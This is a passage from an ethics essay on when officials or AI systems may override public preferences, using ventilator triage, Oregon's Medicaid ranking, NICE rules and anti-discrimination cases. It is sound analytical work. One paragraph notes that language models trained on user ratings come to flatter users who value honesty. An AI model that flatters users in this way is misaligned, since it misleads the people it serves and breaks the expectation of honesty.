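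For example, suppose a doctor thinks that a hospital must not choose patients by birthplace but may favour the young. To explain her view on birthplace, she tries the principle that a hospital should ignore traits that patients cannot change. But patients cannot change their age either, so she must give up favouring the young or amend the principle. She decides to exempt traits that everyone has at some stage of life. Under her new principle, the hospital must still ignore disability, even permanent unconsciousness, but she thinks it would be wrong to give the last ventilator to someone who will never wake up. So she adds an exemption for conditions that leave a patient unable to benefit from treatment, and tests the result on further cases.

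A person seeking reflective equilibrium should start with her considered judgements, the confident and informed ones that are not best explained by self-interest or prejudice. To reach a narrow equilibrium, she makes these judgements fit her principles. To reach a wide one, she also considers rival principles and background theories, such as theories of human psychology.

Consistency alone does not make a view right. In *The ethical canary*, Charlton and DiStefano accept that a health agency could be coherent and immoral. But they treat persistent incoherence as a warning, since an agency whose decisions keep conflicting with its stated policies probably has flawed reasoning.

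### Eight roles for survey evidence

Gustavsson and Lindblom, in *It seems important to study public values regarding priority setting principles*, think it would be strange for a democracy to ignore public views entirely, even though popularity does not make a policy right. Instead of giving those views a fixed weight, they divide reflective equilibrium into four stages. At each stage, researchers can study the content of people's views or the process by which people reach them, which gives eight roles:

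| Stage | Content | Process |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering judgements | What people think after consideration | What makes their judgements vary |
| Formulating principles | Which principles explain their judgements | How people react to principles |
| Working back and forth | How people weigh judgements against principles | Which methods help and which mistakes people make |
| Reaching agreement in society | Which principles people could accept together | What conditions make agreement possible |

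A survey can reveal what people think, but not necessarily what they would think after consideration. *Which features of patients are morally relevant in ventilator triage?* surveyed the British public about 30 features, including age, gender and criminal history. Gustavsson and Lindblom note that the researchers took no steps to separate considered answers from immediate reactions. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's historical work on slavery suggests that powerful people rarely notice their own biases without hearing from those they have power over. Researchers who want considered judgements about giving immigrants ventilators should therefore include immigrants in the process.

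Surveys can also help people choose between principles. In one example, Jack has an equal chance of developing a mild or a very severe impairment, and must take a drug against one of them before he knows which he will get. People have little preference between the drugs. But when half of a group will develop the mild impairment and the other half the severe one, people strongly prefer to treat the second half. The philosophers Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve argue that this favours egalitarianism, the view that it matters when some people are worse off than others. A theory concerned only with how badly off each person is would not explain why the presence of other people makes a difference.

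Psychology can reveal the errors people typically make when they work back and forth between cases and principles. People tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe, and they may value a mug at $20 when they own it but at $15 when they do not. Someone comparing principles of allocation could make similar mistakes.

At the social stage, researchers can ask whether a principle would keep enough support to survive. If people rejected a health service's principles, taxpayers might stop funding it and staff might leave. Gustavsson and Lindblom treat this stability as one consideration among several. It can't be the only one, because a prejudiced society could keep supporting an unfair rule over a fair one.

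None of the eight roles is to count votes. The 60 answers in the ventilator survey are input to the filtering stage, which may exclude many of them as prejudiced.

### Savulescu's collective version

Savulescu proposes using the public's judgements in place of one person's. The fullest account of the method is by Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*. It has four main steps:

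1. Researchers gather public preferences and discard results that depend on wording, question order or passing moods. They also check that the respondents represent the population.
2. Where possible, they compare what people say with what people do.
3. A group that may include policymakers, ethicists, lawyers, scientists and ordinary citizens compares the preferences with the leading ethical theories.
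4. The group drops preferences that all or most reasonable theories reject, and gives more weight to those that several theories support.

The resulting policy then goes through the normal democratic process. Savulescu and colleagues accept that they have no set method for cases where some theories support a popular preference and others reject it. Savulescu also admits that it is unclear when to revise the theory and when to revise the public's judgement.

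Behaviour is not always a reliable guide for correcting stated preferences. Savulescu and colleagues cite surveys in which fewer than 45% of pregnant women said they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, while over 90% of those who receive the diagnosis do so. The two groups may differ, since some women who would continue a pregnancy never take the test. Behaviour can also be more prejudiced than considered opinion. Visitors to the Moral Machine favoured people of high status when choosing in dilemmas but not when stating their preferences on sliders, so correcting their statements to match their choices would bring the bias back.

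Gustavsson and Lindblom object that this approach treats moral theory and public values as separate sources of justification. They think both are inputs to one process of reflection, and that the considered judgement of a member of the public deserves the same weight as a philosopher's.

### The lifeboat and the ventilator

Savulescu's main example comes from the philosopher John Taurek. A rescue boat can reach one sailor to the north or five to the south before a storm drowns them all. Taurek would toss a coin, which gives each of the six a 50% chance. Utilitarians would save the five. So would contractualists who use a simplified version of Rawls's theory, which asks what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing which sailor they were. From behind the veil, saving the larger group gives each person a five in six (about 83%) chance of survival.

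Savulescu reports that 107 of 109 members of the public chose to save the five and two chose to toss a coin. The original article, *The Intensive Care Lifeboat* (Arora, Savulescu and colleagues, 2016), gives 88 of 90, although 109 people completed the survey. Either way, about 98% agreed with two of the three theories. The respondents were paid volunteers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, 87% of them American, and the researchers did not ask for their reasons.

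Agreement was weaker when the difference between patients was small. Asked to choose between an infant who would live to 40 and one who would live to 41, two-thirds of respondents preferred a coin toss.

The ventilator survey by Wilkinson and colleagues found the same pattern for age. Between 71% and 79% of respondents chose the younger patient when the ages were 55 and 82, 66 and 82, or 55 and 71, even though both patients had the same chance of survival and would live equally long afterwards. When the patients were 71 and 72, 65% chose to toss a coin. But when the choice was between a frail 66-year-old and a less frail 82-year-old, 44% chose the older patient and 31% the younger.

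Views on disability were more divided than Savulescu's summary suggests. In three of the four comparisons, about as many people tossed a coin as chose the less disabled patient. In the remaining comparison, where one patient had a profound learning disability, a clear majority (74%) chose the other.

### The algorithm

Savulescu and his co-authors published an algorithm for allocating ventilators in 2020. It works in stages:

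1. If there are enough ventilators, treat everyone who needs one and wants it.
2. If there are not, give priority to patients with a better chance of survival and a shorter expected time on the ventilator.
3. If that is not enough, use further criteria, which may differ between countries.

ECMO machines add oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body. *Ethical factors determining ECMO allocation during the COVID-19 pandemic* describes some of the algorithm's principles as essential in any country and others as optional. The optional criteria include length and quality of life, age, responsibility for illness, social value, past injustice and a lottery. In *Utilitarianism and the pandemic*, Savulescu, Persson and Wilkinson (2020) suggest, for instance, that a health service under severe pressure might ventilate only patients likely to live at least five years with a normal quality of life.

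The second stage aims to save as many lives as possible. If a patient has a chance p of surviving and needs the ventilator for t weeks, the hospital saves an average of p/t lives per week of use. A patient with an 80% chance who needs four weeks scores 0.2, and one with a 60% chance who needs two weeks scores 0.3. In four weeks, the hospital could treat two patients like the second and save an average of 1.2 lives, compared with 0.8 if it treated one like the first.

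In the ventilator example, the two patients have the same chance of survival. If they also need the ventilator for the same length of time, they tie at the second stage. They would also tie on length and quality of life. Birthplace is not among the optional criteria, so a hospital with no other reason to prefer either patient would hold a lottery.

Savulescu and his colleagues did not fully apply the collective method when they designed the algorithm. He says they did not try to make theories and public values cohere. They made saving the most lives compulsory because it was the strongest relevant preference on the Moral Machine and seemed the least controversial. The ventilator survey could not have shaped the algorithm, which was in print by 11 June 2020, before the survey ended on 22 June.

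### Whether agreement screens out prejudice

Savulescu and colleagues test their method on preferences about whom a driverless car should save. They add disability, which the Moral Machine did not include, and compare each preference with three moral theories. Kantians hold that everyone's dignity requires equal treatment.

| Preference | Kantian | Utilitarian | Contractualist |
|---|---|---|---|
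| Save more people | Rejected, on a strict reading | Supported | Supported |
| Save the young | Rejected | Supported | Probably supported |
| Save women | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| Save people without disabilities | Rejected | Depends on how disability affects well-being | Depends on severity |

One proposal is that policymakers should ignore preferences about sex, ethnicity and religion, however popular, because no reasonable theory justifies them. The same test excludes a preference for native-born patients. It has an advantage over Harsanyi's test because it examines what people want rather than why they want it, so the 25 hostile respondents could not get their preferences counted by hiding their reason.

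Two of the theories give weaker grounds for rejecting discrimination than the table suggests. Savulescu and colleagues think that a person behind the veil of ignorance would want men and women to have equal chances, but self-interest alone does not lead to that conclusion. Someone equally likely to be either ventilator patient has a 50% chance of survival under either a coin toss or a rule that always saves the native-born patient. A utilitarian who counts only the patients' benefits will be indifferent too, because either rule saves one life. If the deliberators take indifference to mean that a preference is acceptable, the 60 votes still decide the outcome. To reject the preference, contractualists and utilitarians need a further reason, such as the harm of living in a society that ranks some of its members below others.

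Ethical theories can even support a prejudiced preference when an inequality already exists. Suppose poverty and discrimination shorten the lives of an ethnic minority. A utilitarian who counts expected years of life will then tend to favour the majority, as will a public prejudiced against the minority. The method would count this agreement in the preference's favour. The same reasoning would favour women, who outlive men in nearly every country. As Savulescu, Persson and Wilkinson acknowledge, utilitarians can reply that a rule against discrimination has better consequences overall than judging each case separately. That reply depends on evidence about the rule's effects.

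Public support for saving people without disabilities may come from false beliefs about how unhappy disabled people are. If utilitarians rely on quality-of-life weights that reflect the same beliefs, they will agree with the public because both are mistaken. Savulescu and colleagues recognise this danger and call for better evidence on disability and well-being. They would still consider severe conditions such as permanent unconsciousness, where the patient may gain nothing from treatment.

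Agreement between theories is also weaker evidence when the theories are similar. In the survey of infants' treatment, 93% chose the infant with the better chance of survival when asked directly, and 89% did so when asked to choose a policy behind a veil of ignorance. Contractualism, in this simple form, will often give the same answer as utilitarianism, so counting them as two votes against one Kantian vote can count the same view twice. A different list of theories could reverse the majority, which gives whoever draws up the list much of the power that Goodin's launderers would have.

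Whoever decides how preferences are corrected keeps that power even when software does the correcting. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* describes a system of language models that works through 20 steps of reflective equilibrium and records where intuitions conflict with principles. People can inspect and challenge the reasoning, but according to the article, the system does not establish moral truth.

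Savulescu and colleagues also want people to audit the decisions of driverless cars and other AI systems against the best ethical theories, even when developers have corrected the preferences used as inputs. An audit of the hospital's system could check whether immigrants received ventilators as often as native-born patients with the same prospects. It would reveal a bias even if every respondent in the original survey had given an acceptable reason.

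## Conditions that justify overriding a public preference

Suppose an audit finds that immigrants get fewer ventilators than native-born patients with the same prospects, because the hospital's system follows the public. The hospital then has to decide whether to override the public. There are five main reasons it might give for overriding a preference:

- The preference denies some people equal standing or violates a right.
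- It rests on a false belief.
- It conflicts with principles that the same people hold.
- The people who would bear its cost were absent from the survey or outvoted.
- The harm it would cause is grave or irreversible.

Only the denial of equal standing or a right is enough by itself to justify overriding a preference. The other conditions can justify asking people again, weighting some answers differently, or requiring stronger evidence.

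### Equal standing and rights

People who lose a vote have a reason to accept the result if everyone's vote counted equally. They lose that reason if the result treats them as lesser members of the community. A rule that puts every immigrant behind every native-born patient does this, even if its supporters feel no hostility. Rights limit majorities in a similar way. If 90% of the public wanted surgeons to take a kidney from every prisoner without consent, surgeons would still have to refuse, even though the kidneys would save lives.

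A preference can mention a trait without denying anyone equal standing. A health service that offers breast screening to women but not to most men is directing care to where it does the most good, without implying that men are worth less. Appealing to a right also may not settle whether to override a preference. If two patients need a ventilator and a hospital has only one, both have a right to life, but the hospital cannot save them both. It can only avoid choosing between them on grounds that treat one as worth less.

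### False beliefs

In one version of the ventilator example, 15 respondents chose the native-born patient only because they were wrong about immigrants' medical prospects. If a hospital counted their answers, it would be acting on that error.

A preference can be right even when it rests on a mistaken belief. Suppose most people want free flu vaccines because they think the vaccine also prevents colds. If the vaccine is worth its cost for preventing flu alone, their mistake is no reason to stop offering it. A false belief therefore justifies correcting people and asking them again, or estimating what they would say if they knew the truth. If they would still want the same thing, overriding them requires another reason.

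### Oregon's telephone survey

Oregon's attempt to ration health care in the early 1990s raised questions about false beliefs and equal standing. The federal government and the states jointly fund Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for poor Americans. Oregon wanted to extend it to everyone below the federal poverty line and limit the cost by covering fewer treatments. A state commission would rank about 700 pairs of conditions and treatments, and Medicaid would pay for as many as the budget allowed, starting from the top.

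The commission wanted the ranking to reflect public values. *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences*, an appendix to the Office of Technology Assessment's (1992) evaluation for Congress, describes how the state collected them. In early 1990 interviewers made about 4,500 telephone calls and completed 1,001 interviews. They told respondents to imagine each of 6 limitations on daily life and 23 health problems as permanent, and to rate it from 0 ("as bad as death") to 100 (good health). Researchers used the average ratings to calculate how much each problem takes away from perfect health, on a scale from 0 to 1. They combined these weights with doctors' estimates of how well each treatment works.

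More than half of the weights that the Office of Technology Assessment could compare were within 20% of those from an earlier survey in San Diego, but three were very different:

| Problem | Loss in Oregon | Loss in San Diego |
|---|---|---|
| Bad burns over large areas | 0.372 | 0.367 |
| Using a walker or a wheelchair under one's own control | 0.373 | 0.060 |
| Being in bed or in a wheelchair that someone else controls | 0.560 | 0.077 |
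| Losing consciousness from seizures, blackouts or coma | 0.114 | 0.407 |

Ten years in a wheelchair that someone else controls, with nothing else wrong, would be worth 4.4 years of perfect health by Oregon's weight and 9.2 by San Diego's. The difference probably comes from how Oregon asked its questions. Respondents compared each wheelchair state with perfect health, so the weights included everything they associated with using a wheelchair. They rated loss of consciousness only as an addition to being bedridden in a nursing home, so it seemed to make little difference. Also, 38% of respondents gave some logically inconsistent answers, and eight rated the best possible health below the worst.

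### The refusal and the revised plan

Oregon needed federal permission for its plan, and on 3 August 1992 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) refused. HHS (1992) objected that the ranking rested largely on the premise that a disabled person's life is worth less, which it considered incompatible with the Americans with Disabilities Act. It said the telephone survey "quantifies stereotypic assumptions about persons with disabilities". HHS cited research showing that people without a disability underestimate the quality of life of those who have it. Oregon's own commission had found that people who had experienced a problem thought it less severe than others did.

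Oregon's lawyers argued that the survey had only a limited effect on the ranking. The Office of Technology Assessment likewise concluded that the estimates of benefit, which used the survey weights, were not an important influence on the order of the list. But HHS pointed to Oregon's own analysis, in which replacing the survey's values with a constant 0.5 moved more than 120 services at least 30 places, and one of them 161 places. Both findings can be true, since about five-sixths of the services moved fewer than 30 places. However, a move of 30 places could decide whether Medicaid paid for a treatment near the cut-off.

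Some of HHS's objections would have remained even with better information. The commissioners had also moved treatments up and down the list by hand, partly according to how well patients would function afterwards. HHS rejected this too, and ruled out any method that deliberately rationed care by associating disability with a low quality of life. It also objected that Oregon would pay for liver transplants for cirrhosis unless alcohol had caused it, with no medical evidence for the distinction.

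Oregon submitted an amended plan later that year. According to *Breakthrough or Barrier?* (1993), a summary by the National Academy for State Health Policy, the Justice Department asked for more changes in January 1993. Oregon could rank treatments by medical effectiveness, but could not make coverage depend on whether a treatment removed every symptom or restored particular abilities. The Clinton administration approved the plan in March. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Oregon Wins OK to Ration Medical Care* that the plan would cover another 120,000 people. According to the Roanoke Times, Oregon proposed to pay for 568 of the 688 conditions and treatments then on the list.

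### Conflict with people's own principles

People sometimes want things that their own principles forbid. Visitors to the Moral Machine, for example, favoured executives in the dilemmas but not when stating their views directly. In *Position*, an essay on what AI systems should aim at, Kazeev and Phan (2026) give the example of language model users, who say they value honesty but tend to rate answers higher when the model agrees with them. A developer who trains on these ratings gets a model that flatters users, which few of them would say they wanted.

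The argument for overriding such a preference is that people would disown it themselves, but when a principle and a choice conflict, the principle may be wrong. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes that helping a slave escape is wrong, but he helps Jim escape. Correcting Huck's choice to fit his principle would send Jim back to slavery.

An inconsistency in people's views is therefore a reason to ask them which view they would keep after thinking about it. Some will keep the prejudiced choice, and a developer then needs another reason to override them.

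### People who were absent or outvoted

A hospital's survey doesn't measure the views of people it leaves out, and an average can hide the views of a small group with the most at stake. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) studied this problem in welfare systems in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*. Governments can use AI to decide claims faster, but it may wrongly reject more people. The researchers ran three experiments with 3,249 people in the United States and Britain, and compared benefit claimants with non-claimants.

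In their first experiment, 987 Americans compared officials, who took eight weeks to decide claims, with an AI system that was one to six weeks faster but wrongly rejected 5% to 30% more claims. For each of 36 combinations of speed and error rate, participants scored their preference from 0 (definitely an official) to 100 (definitely the AI). Some answered for themselves, while others answered as they thought a member of the other group would. On average, people who answered for themselves accepted 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections for each week saved.

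Claimants were on average 5.9 points less willing than others to let the AI decide. Only about a fifth of the sample were claimants, so the overall average was about 1.2 points from the non-claimants' average and 4.7 points from the claimants'. A government that designed its system to match the overall average would mostly be following the preferences of people whom the system would never assess.

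The second experiment involved 1,462 people in Britain, about half of them claimants. The gap was similar, at 5.7 points. Telling people they could appeal to an official made no significant difference.

Non-claimants also overestimated claimants' willingness to accept the AI, by 6.4 points in the first experiment and by 4.2 in the second, even though the second paid them for accurate guesses. Asking the majority to imagine being a claimant is therefore a poor substitute for asking claimants. Claimants underestimated non-claimants' willingness by 4.8 points in the first experiment, but their error in the second was only 0.9 points and could have been due to chance.

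In the third experiment, 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI systems with different speeds and error rates. Claimants gave about 9% less weight to errors than non-claimants did, which does not support the idea that claimants are more afraid of wrongful rejection. The main difference was that they gave about 51% less weight to speed, the benefit that governments usually advertise.

These results are a good reason to report claimants' views separately and perhaps give them extra weight. They do not justify overriding everyone else, because a gap of six points out of 100 is small and claimants can be wrong too. Every vote has losers, and some of them bear most of the burden. Factory owners who lose a vote on pollution limits will pay for the filters, but that does not make the limits unfair. If the people who bear the burden did not take part, the remedy is to ask them, but if they took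 part and lost, they need a further complaint, such as a denial of equal standing, to justify an override.

### Grave or irreversible harm

Officials have a reason to be more careful about following public preferences when lives are at stake, because a death can't be reversed the way excess tax can be refunded. Suppose a town votes to put off repairing a dam, which saves each household £50, and engineers warn that a collapse would probably kill ten people downstream. An official could reasonably override the vote without first finding out whether the voters were prejudiced or confused.

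Grave harm alone does not justify overriding a public preference, because people may reasonably accept some risk of death. Drivers know that lower speed limits would save lives, yet few people think the public should have no say in setting them. In the ventilator example, one patient will die whatever the hospital does, so the gravity of the harm is not a reason to choose either patient over the other.

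The reason for someone's loss matters too. In *If You're a Rawlsian, How Come You're So Close to Utilitarianism*, Badano (2017) objects to making individuals bear serious losses merely to increase a group's total benefit. The people below the dam could object that they were risking death to save many households £50 each. A patient who loses a ventilator to someone more likely to survive has a weaker complaint, because the ventilator went to another individual with a stronger claim.

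When the harm is grave, officials should require less proof of the other faults before they intervene. A slight suspicion that answers reflect a false belief would matter little in a survey about hospital menus, but would justify a second survey if the answers decided who got a ventilator.

### How far an override should go

An override should remove only what is wrong with a preference. HHS mostly kept to this limit in Oregon. It let the state set priorities and consult the public, and it accepted disability-neutral factors such as cost. As an example, it cited a Supreme Court decision that had allowed a state to cut Medicaid hospital coverage from 20 days to 14 for everyone. HHS also did not insist that Oregon cover transplants for every patient with alcoholic cirrhosis, and suggested that the state might require evidence that these patients had enough support to stay in treatment for alcoholism.

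HHS held up the whole plan while Oregon removed the offending parts. If this delayed the plan by the full seven months between refusal and approval, the 120,000 people waiting for insurance lost about 70,000 person-years of cover. The health secretary, Louis Sullivan, replied to critics that Oregon would otherwise have faced a lawsuit that blocked the plan for years (letter reprinted in Terdal 2024, *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List*). If he was right, the refusal may have saved time.

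The Justice Department's view of infertility treatment is harder to defend. NASHP reports that the department held that Oregon should not refuse to fund it on the basis that Oregonians did not value it highly. Infertility counts as a disability under the act, so a low ranking could reflect a low opinion of infertile people. But it could also reflect a legitimate view that cancer treatment is more urgent. Overriding every low ranking for a disability on the assumption of prejudice would leave the public very little to decide.

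The US government has since moved from objecting to particular surveys to restricting the use of the QALY itself. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 barred Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled people, from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide coverage. A 2024 HHS rule bars organisations that receive HHS funding from denying disabled people equal access to care by using a measure that values extending life less because of disability. The rule does not ban other uses of QALYs.

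Oregon went further. As of January 2025, the state commission that ranks treatments may not use QALYs or similar measures (Gingerich, 2024, *Changes to HERC statute*). It can still consider improvements in quality of life that patients report, and it can use studies that contain QALYs if it removes those figures under certain safeguards. The Oregon Health Authority, which had worried about losing access to important research, supported this version. The ban is broader than the discrimination it aims to prevent, because it also covers comparisons between treatments for the same patients, where disability may make no difference.

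Drug companies may also benefit from such bans, since a drug with a high cost per QALY is harder to reject if officials cannot calculate that cost. The Lund Report's *Bill targets cost control technique critics call discriminatory* notes that the drug companies' trade group had pressed another Oregon board not to use the measure, though the group took no position on the 2024 bill. The companies' interest does not weaken disabled people's objection, but it is a reason to check whether a narrower rule would protect disabled people equally well.

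### NICE's limits on age

England's NICE has kept the QALY and limited how traits such as age may affect decisions. Its 2005 guidelines, quoted in *Cost-Effectiveness and the Avoidance of Discrimination in Healthcare* (Lippert-Rasmussen, 2022), allowed age discrimination "where age is an indicator of benefit or risk". This can favour older patients. Two of NICE's leaders give the example of an osteoporosis treatment that is better value at 70 than at 50, because older patients have a higher risk of complications.

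By that standard, NICE could not follow the public in preferring a 35-year-old to a 50-year-old when each would gain 20 years, because age would not indicate who benefits more. Britain's Equality Act 2010, by contrast, allows a service to treat people differently because of age if this is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. It provides no such general defence for direct discrimination by race.

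NICE also has considerations that may favour particular groups. Badano lists extra priority for disadvantaged people and special attention to children among those it had adopted by 2017. The extra weight for severe illness can favour the young without mentioning age. Under the cut-offs that NICE introduced in 2022, a treatment gets the weight of 1.7 if patients would otherwise lose at least 18 QALYs, or at least 95% of those they could expect in normal health. Take two patients who would each lose half of their expected QALYs:

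| Patient | QALYs expected in normal health | QALYs lost to illness | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 30 | 40 | 20 | 1.7 |
| Aged 75 | 8 | 4 | 1 |

The older patient would need to lose at least 85% of her expected QALYs to get any extra weight. To learn how much priority its rules gave to the young, a hospital would have to examine their results as well as check whether they mention age.

### A fixed floor for AI systems

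Developers could avoid judging each preference separately by setting minimum standards that no majority can change. Kazeev and Phan propose a floor with four parts:

| Part | What it requires | How developers could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Advice that achieves the user's goal | Results, such as whether patients recover |
| Accuracy | True statements about the world | Forecasting scores |
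| Honesty | No statements that the system's own estimates indicate are false or misleading | Whether its stated confidence matches its internal probabilities |
| Lawfulness | No help with fraud, bribery or evading the courts | Whether people can rely on predictable, uniformly applied rules |

Competence is the goal, and the other three parts limit how a system may pursue it. For example, a medical system may not exaggerate a drug's benefits, even if that would persuade more patients to take it. If no useful answer is possible within these limits, the system should refuse. Within the limits, it can adapt to local customs and to differing views on questions such as how far children should support their elderly parents.

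They want a floor because many widespread views are harmful. They cite estimates that about 30% of adults worldwide think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly, and that 67 countries criminalise consensual sex between people of the same sex. A system that copied each population's views would repeat these attitudes wherever they were common.

The accuracy requirement deals with false beliefs, because a system that must be right about immigrants' prospects cannot repeat the mistake of the 15 respondents. The lawfulness requirement stops discrimination only where the law forbids it. A country could pass a law that gives ventilators to native-born patients first, publish it and apply it in the same way everywhere. A hospital's system would meet all four standards if it followed that law competently, estimated every patient's prospects accurately and was honest about why immigrants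 come last.

Kazeev and Phan say they are defending predictable and uniform rules, not the justice of every law. They also say a system need not carry out every lawful request, so developers would be free to refuse. But none of the four parts gives developers a reason to refuse. Their discussion of unjust laws concentrates on laws that force a system to say something false, but a law can discriminate without requiring anyone to lie.

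Kazeev and Phan leave a disagreement to local preference if no external standard shows that one side is right and both sides are compatible with the floor. The preference for native-born patients seems to pass that test. They plainly do not want systems to endorse caste segregation or misogyny, but they say that values such as gender roles have no external standard. To exclude such views, they need a moral principle that is missing from their list.

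An immigrant's claim to fair treatment should not depend on evidence about economic growth, even though a competent system may advise against many discriminatory practices because discriminatory societies tend to fail. The disability law that HHS used against Oregon had taken effect only a month before the refusal, but undervaluing disabled people's lives was already just as unfair.

Adding equal standing as a fifth part would close the gap, but it would also weaken what Kazeev and Phan see as the floor's main advantage. Developers cannot test for equal standing with a forecasting score, so they would have to make and defend a moral judgement.

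### Two kinds of error

Anyone who decides whether to override a preference can make two mistakes. They can follow a prejudice, or they can overrule a legitimate view. Let p be the probability that the preference is discriminatory, D the harm of following it if it is, and L the harm of overruling it if it is legitimate. The expected harm is pD from following the preference and (1 − p)L from overruling it. Overruling does less expected harm when

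p > L / (D + L)

| Harm of following a prejudice, compared with overruling a legitimate view | Override if the chance of prejudice exceeds |
|---|---|
| A quarter as bad | 80% |
| Equally bad | 50% |
| Four times as bad | 20% |
| Nineteen times as bad | 5% |

Nobody can measure D and L precisely, but the formula shows why it can be right to override a preference that is probably innocent. If p is 1, overriding is always justified under the formula, however many people it would disappoint. This fits the view that a clear denial of equal standing is enough by itself to justify overriding a preference.

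Following a public prejudice usually harms a group that may be too small to change the policy by voting, while overruling a legitimate view mostly harms the majority, who can campaign to reverse the decision. Where the stakes are similar, this favours protecting the minority.

Officials still have reasons to be cautious about overriding public preferences. People may stop trusting a government that they see ignoring their views. In the British experiment on welfare, Dong and colleagues found that the less people wanted an AI system to decide claims, the more they expected its use to reduce their trust in the government. Officials can also discriminate where the public would not, as the hospital in the cataract experiment did.

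### The ventilator and priority for the young

The five conditions give different results for a preference for native-born patients and a preference for younger ones:

| Condition | Native-born patients first | Younger patients first |
|---|---|---|
| Denies equal standing or a right | Yes | Disputed |
| Rests on a false belief | For some respondents, in one version | Not if respondents know that both patients would benefit equally |
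| Conflicts with people's own principles | Possibly, since the survey offered no coin toss | Evidence conflicts |
| Those who bear the cost were absent or outvoted | Likely for immigrants | Possible for older people |
| Causes grave or irreversible harm | Yes | Yes |

The hospital should override the preference for native-born patients because it denies immigrants equal standing. A coin toss would also save one patient, so the override loses no lives. L is therefore small, and even a modest chance of prejudice would be enough to justify the override. The override should only remove birthplace from the decision. It would go too far to give the ventilator to the immigrant every time, or to discard the public's views on chances of survival or which selection rule to use.

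Giving priority to younger patients is harder to judge. Lippert-Rasmussen notes that people generally favour younger patients, and infers that giving older people less treatment presumably does not mark them as having lower moral status. But popularity is weak evidence, because insulting rules can be popular too. The views of older people would be better evidence. If most 80-year-olds accepted the rule, as Alan Williams did in old age, it would be hard to call it insulting to them.

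Overruling the public could also do serious harm in this case. If young patients have a stronger claim because they have had less life, a hospital that ignores age will let some people die who should have had priority. If they don't, a hospital that favours them wrongs older patients. The two errors look about equally bad, so an official should override the preference only if it is more likely than not to be discriminatory. Reasonable people can disagree about whether it is, as Australian doctors and Spain's health ministry did.

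A hospital that follows the public's preference for younger patients can still limit any wrong this does. It could consider age only when patients have similar chances of survival, ignore small age differences and avoid a fixed age above which nobody gets a ventilator. Most respondents in the British ventilator survey preferred a coin toss when the patients were a year apart in age, so always choosing the younger patient would go further than the public wanted.

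## Who may override

Someone can be right about overriding a public preference and still have no authority to do it. Suppose a programmer at the company that built the hospital's system secretly deletes birthplace from the data, so that the survey no longer reduces immigrants' chances. The result is fair, but neither the hospital nor the public knows about the change, and a colleague who dislikes priority for the young could as easily delete age. Even when a preference's faults justify overriding it, whether a particular person or body may do so depends on who gave them that power and on whether the people affected can find out about the decision, challenge it and get it corrected.

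An override can happen in at least four places:

| Place | Example | How people can contest it | Who can correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislation and courts | A law against discrimination in hiring | Campaign, vote, sue or appeal | The legislature or a higher court |
| Public agency | The federal refusal of Oregon's plan | Submit objections or a new plan, or sue | The agency, a court or the legislature |
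| Developer's written rules | A rule about hateful requests | Criticise the rule or change supplier | The company, or a legislature that regulates it |
| Model's judgement in a single case | A refusal to rank patients by birthplace | Ask for its reasons or turn to a person | The user, or the developer through further training |

Overrides generally become quicker and cheaper further down the table, and harder for outsiders to notice and challenge.

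### Laws against discrimination

Anti-discrimination law is the clearest example of an authorised override. Elected legislators pass it in public before a particular dispute arises, courts give reasons when they apply it, and voters can replace the legislators. Germany's ban on weighing lives by personal characteristics began as an ethics commission's Rule 9 and gained this kind of authority when parliament enacted it.

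Courts can also refuse to act on prejudice that nobody has put to a vote. In *Palmore v. Sidoti* (1984), the US Supreme Court considered a custody dispute between divorced white parents in Florida. The father had asked for custody of their daughter, who lived with her mother, because the mother was living with a black man, whom she later married. The Florida judge found both parents devoted to the child and had no complaint about their homes or new partners. He did not accept the father's resentment as a sufficient reason, but he gave the father custody because he expected the girl to suffer from other people's attitudes to a racially mixed household.

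The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the decision. Chief Justice Burger accepted that the child might face extra pressures and that the state had a duty of the highest order to protect her. But he wrote that the law cannot, "directly or indirectly", give effect to private biases.

This goes further than refusing to count prejudiced votes. The Florida judge was trying to do what was best for the child, as state law required, and prejudice affected his ruling only through his prediction of her future. An AI system that predicted which home would make a child happier could recommend the father for the same reason, even if its developers never collected anyone's views on mixed marriages. Removing opinion surveys from a system's data would not be enough to keep public prejudice out of its decisions.

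*Palmore* concerned race and a state court's decision, and the constitutional guarantee behind it restricts government. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers private employers and forbids them to refuse someone a job because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It makes an exception where religion, sex or national origin is a genuine qualification "reasonably necessary to the normal operation" of the business, but makes no such exception for race or colour.

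Pan American World Airways relied on that exception when it rejected Celio Diaz, who applied to be a flight attendant in 1967. The airline hired only women for the job. A trial court sided with Pan Am after finding that passengers overwhelmingly preferred women and hearing a psychiatrist testify about passengers' special psychological needs in an aircraft cabin. The federal appeals court reversed the ruling in *Celio Diaz, Jr. v. Pan American World Airways, Inc.* (1971). Judge Tuttle reasoned that an airline's primary function is to carry people safely, and that nobody had suggested male stewards made flights less safe. Pan Am already employed 283 male stewards on foreign flights.

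Tuttle also rejected passengers' preferences as a justification, because the act was largely meant to overcome such prejudices. Customers' preferences could count only if they reflected the company's inability to provide its basic service. Pan Am could turn down an individual man who was bad at reassuring nervous passengers, but it could not exclude all men just because it expected most of them to be bad at it.

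Three public bodies contributed to this override. Congress passed the act, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the agency that enforces it, issued a guideline against refusing people jobs because of customers' preferences. The appeals court then adopted the guideline and reversed the trial court's decision. The process took almost four years. Pan Am never hired Diaz, but the ruling opened the job to men at every American airline.

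An authorised override may still rest on little deliberation. The House of Representatives added the word "sex" to the bill on the floor one day before passing it, with little relevant debate, so Tuttle had to infer the purpose largely from the statute's wording. Legislators can also share the public's prejudices. If they passed a law that gave ventilators to native-born patients first, immigrants would need a constitution that forbade such a law and a court willing to strike it down.

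### What agencies owe the public

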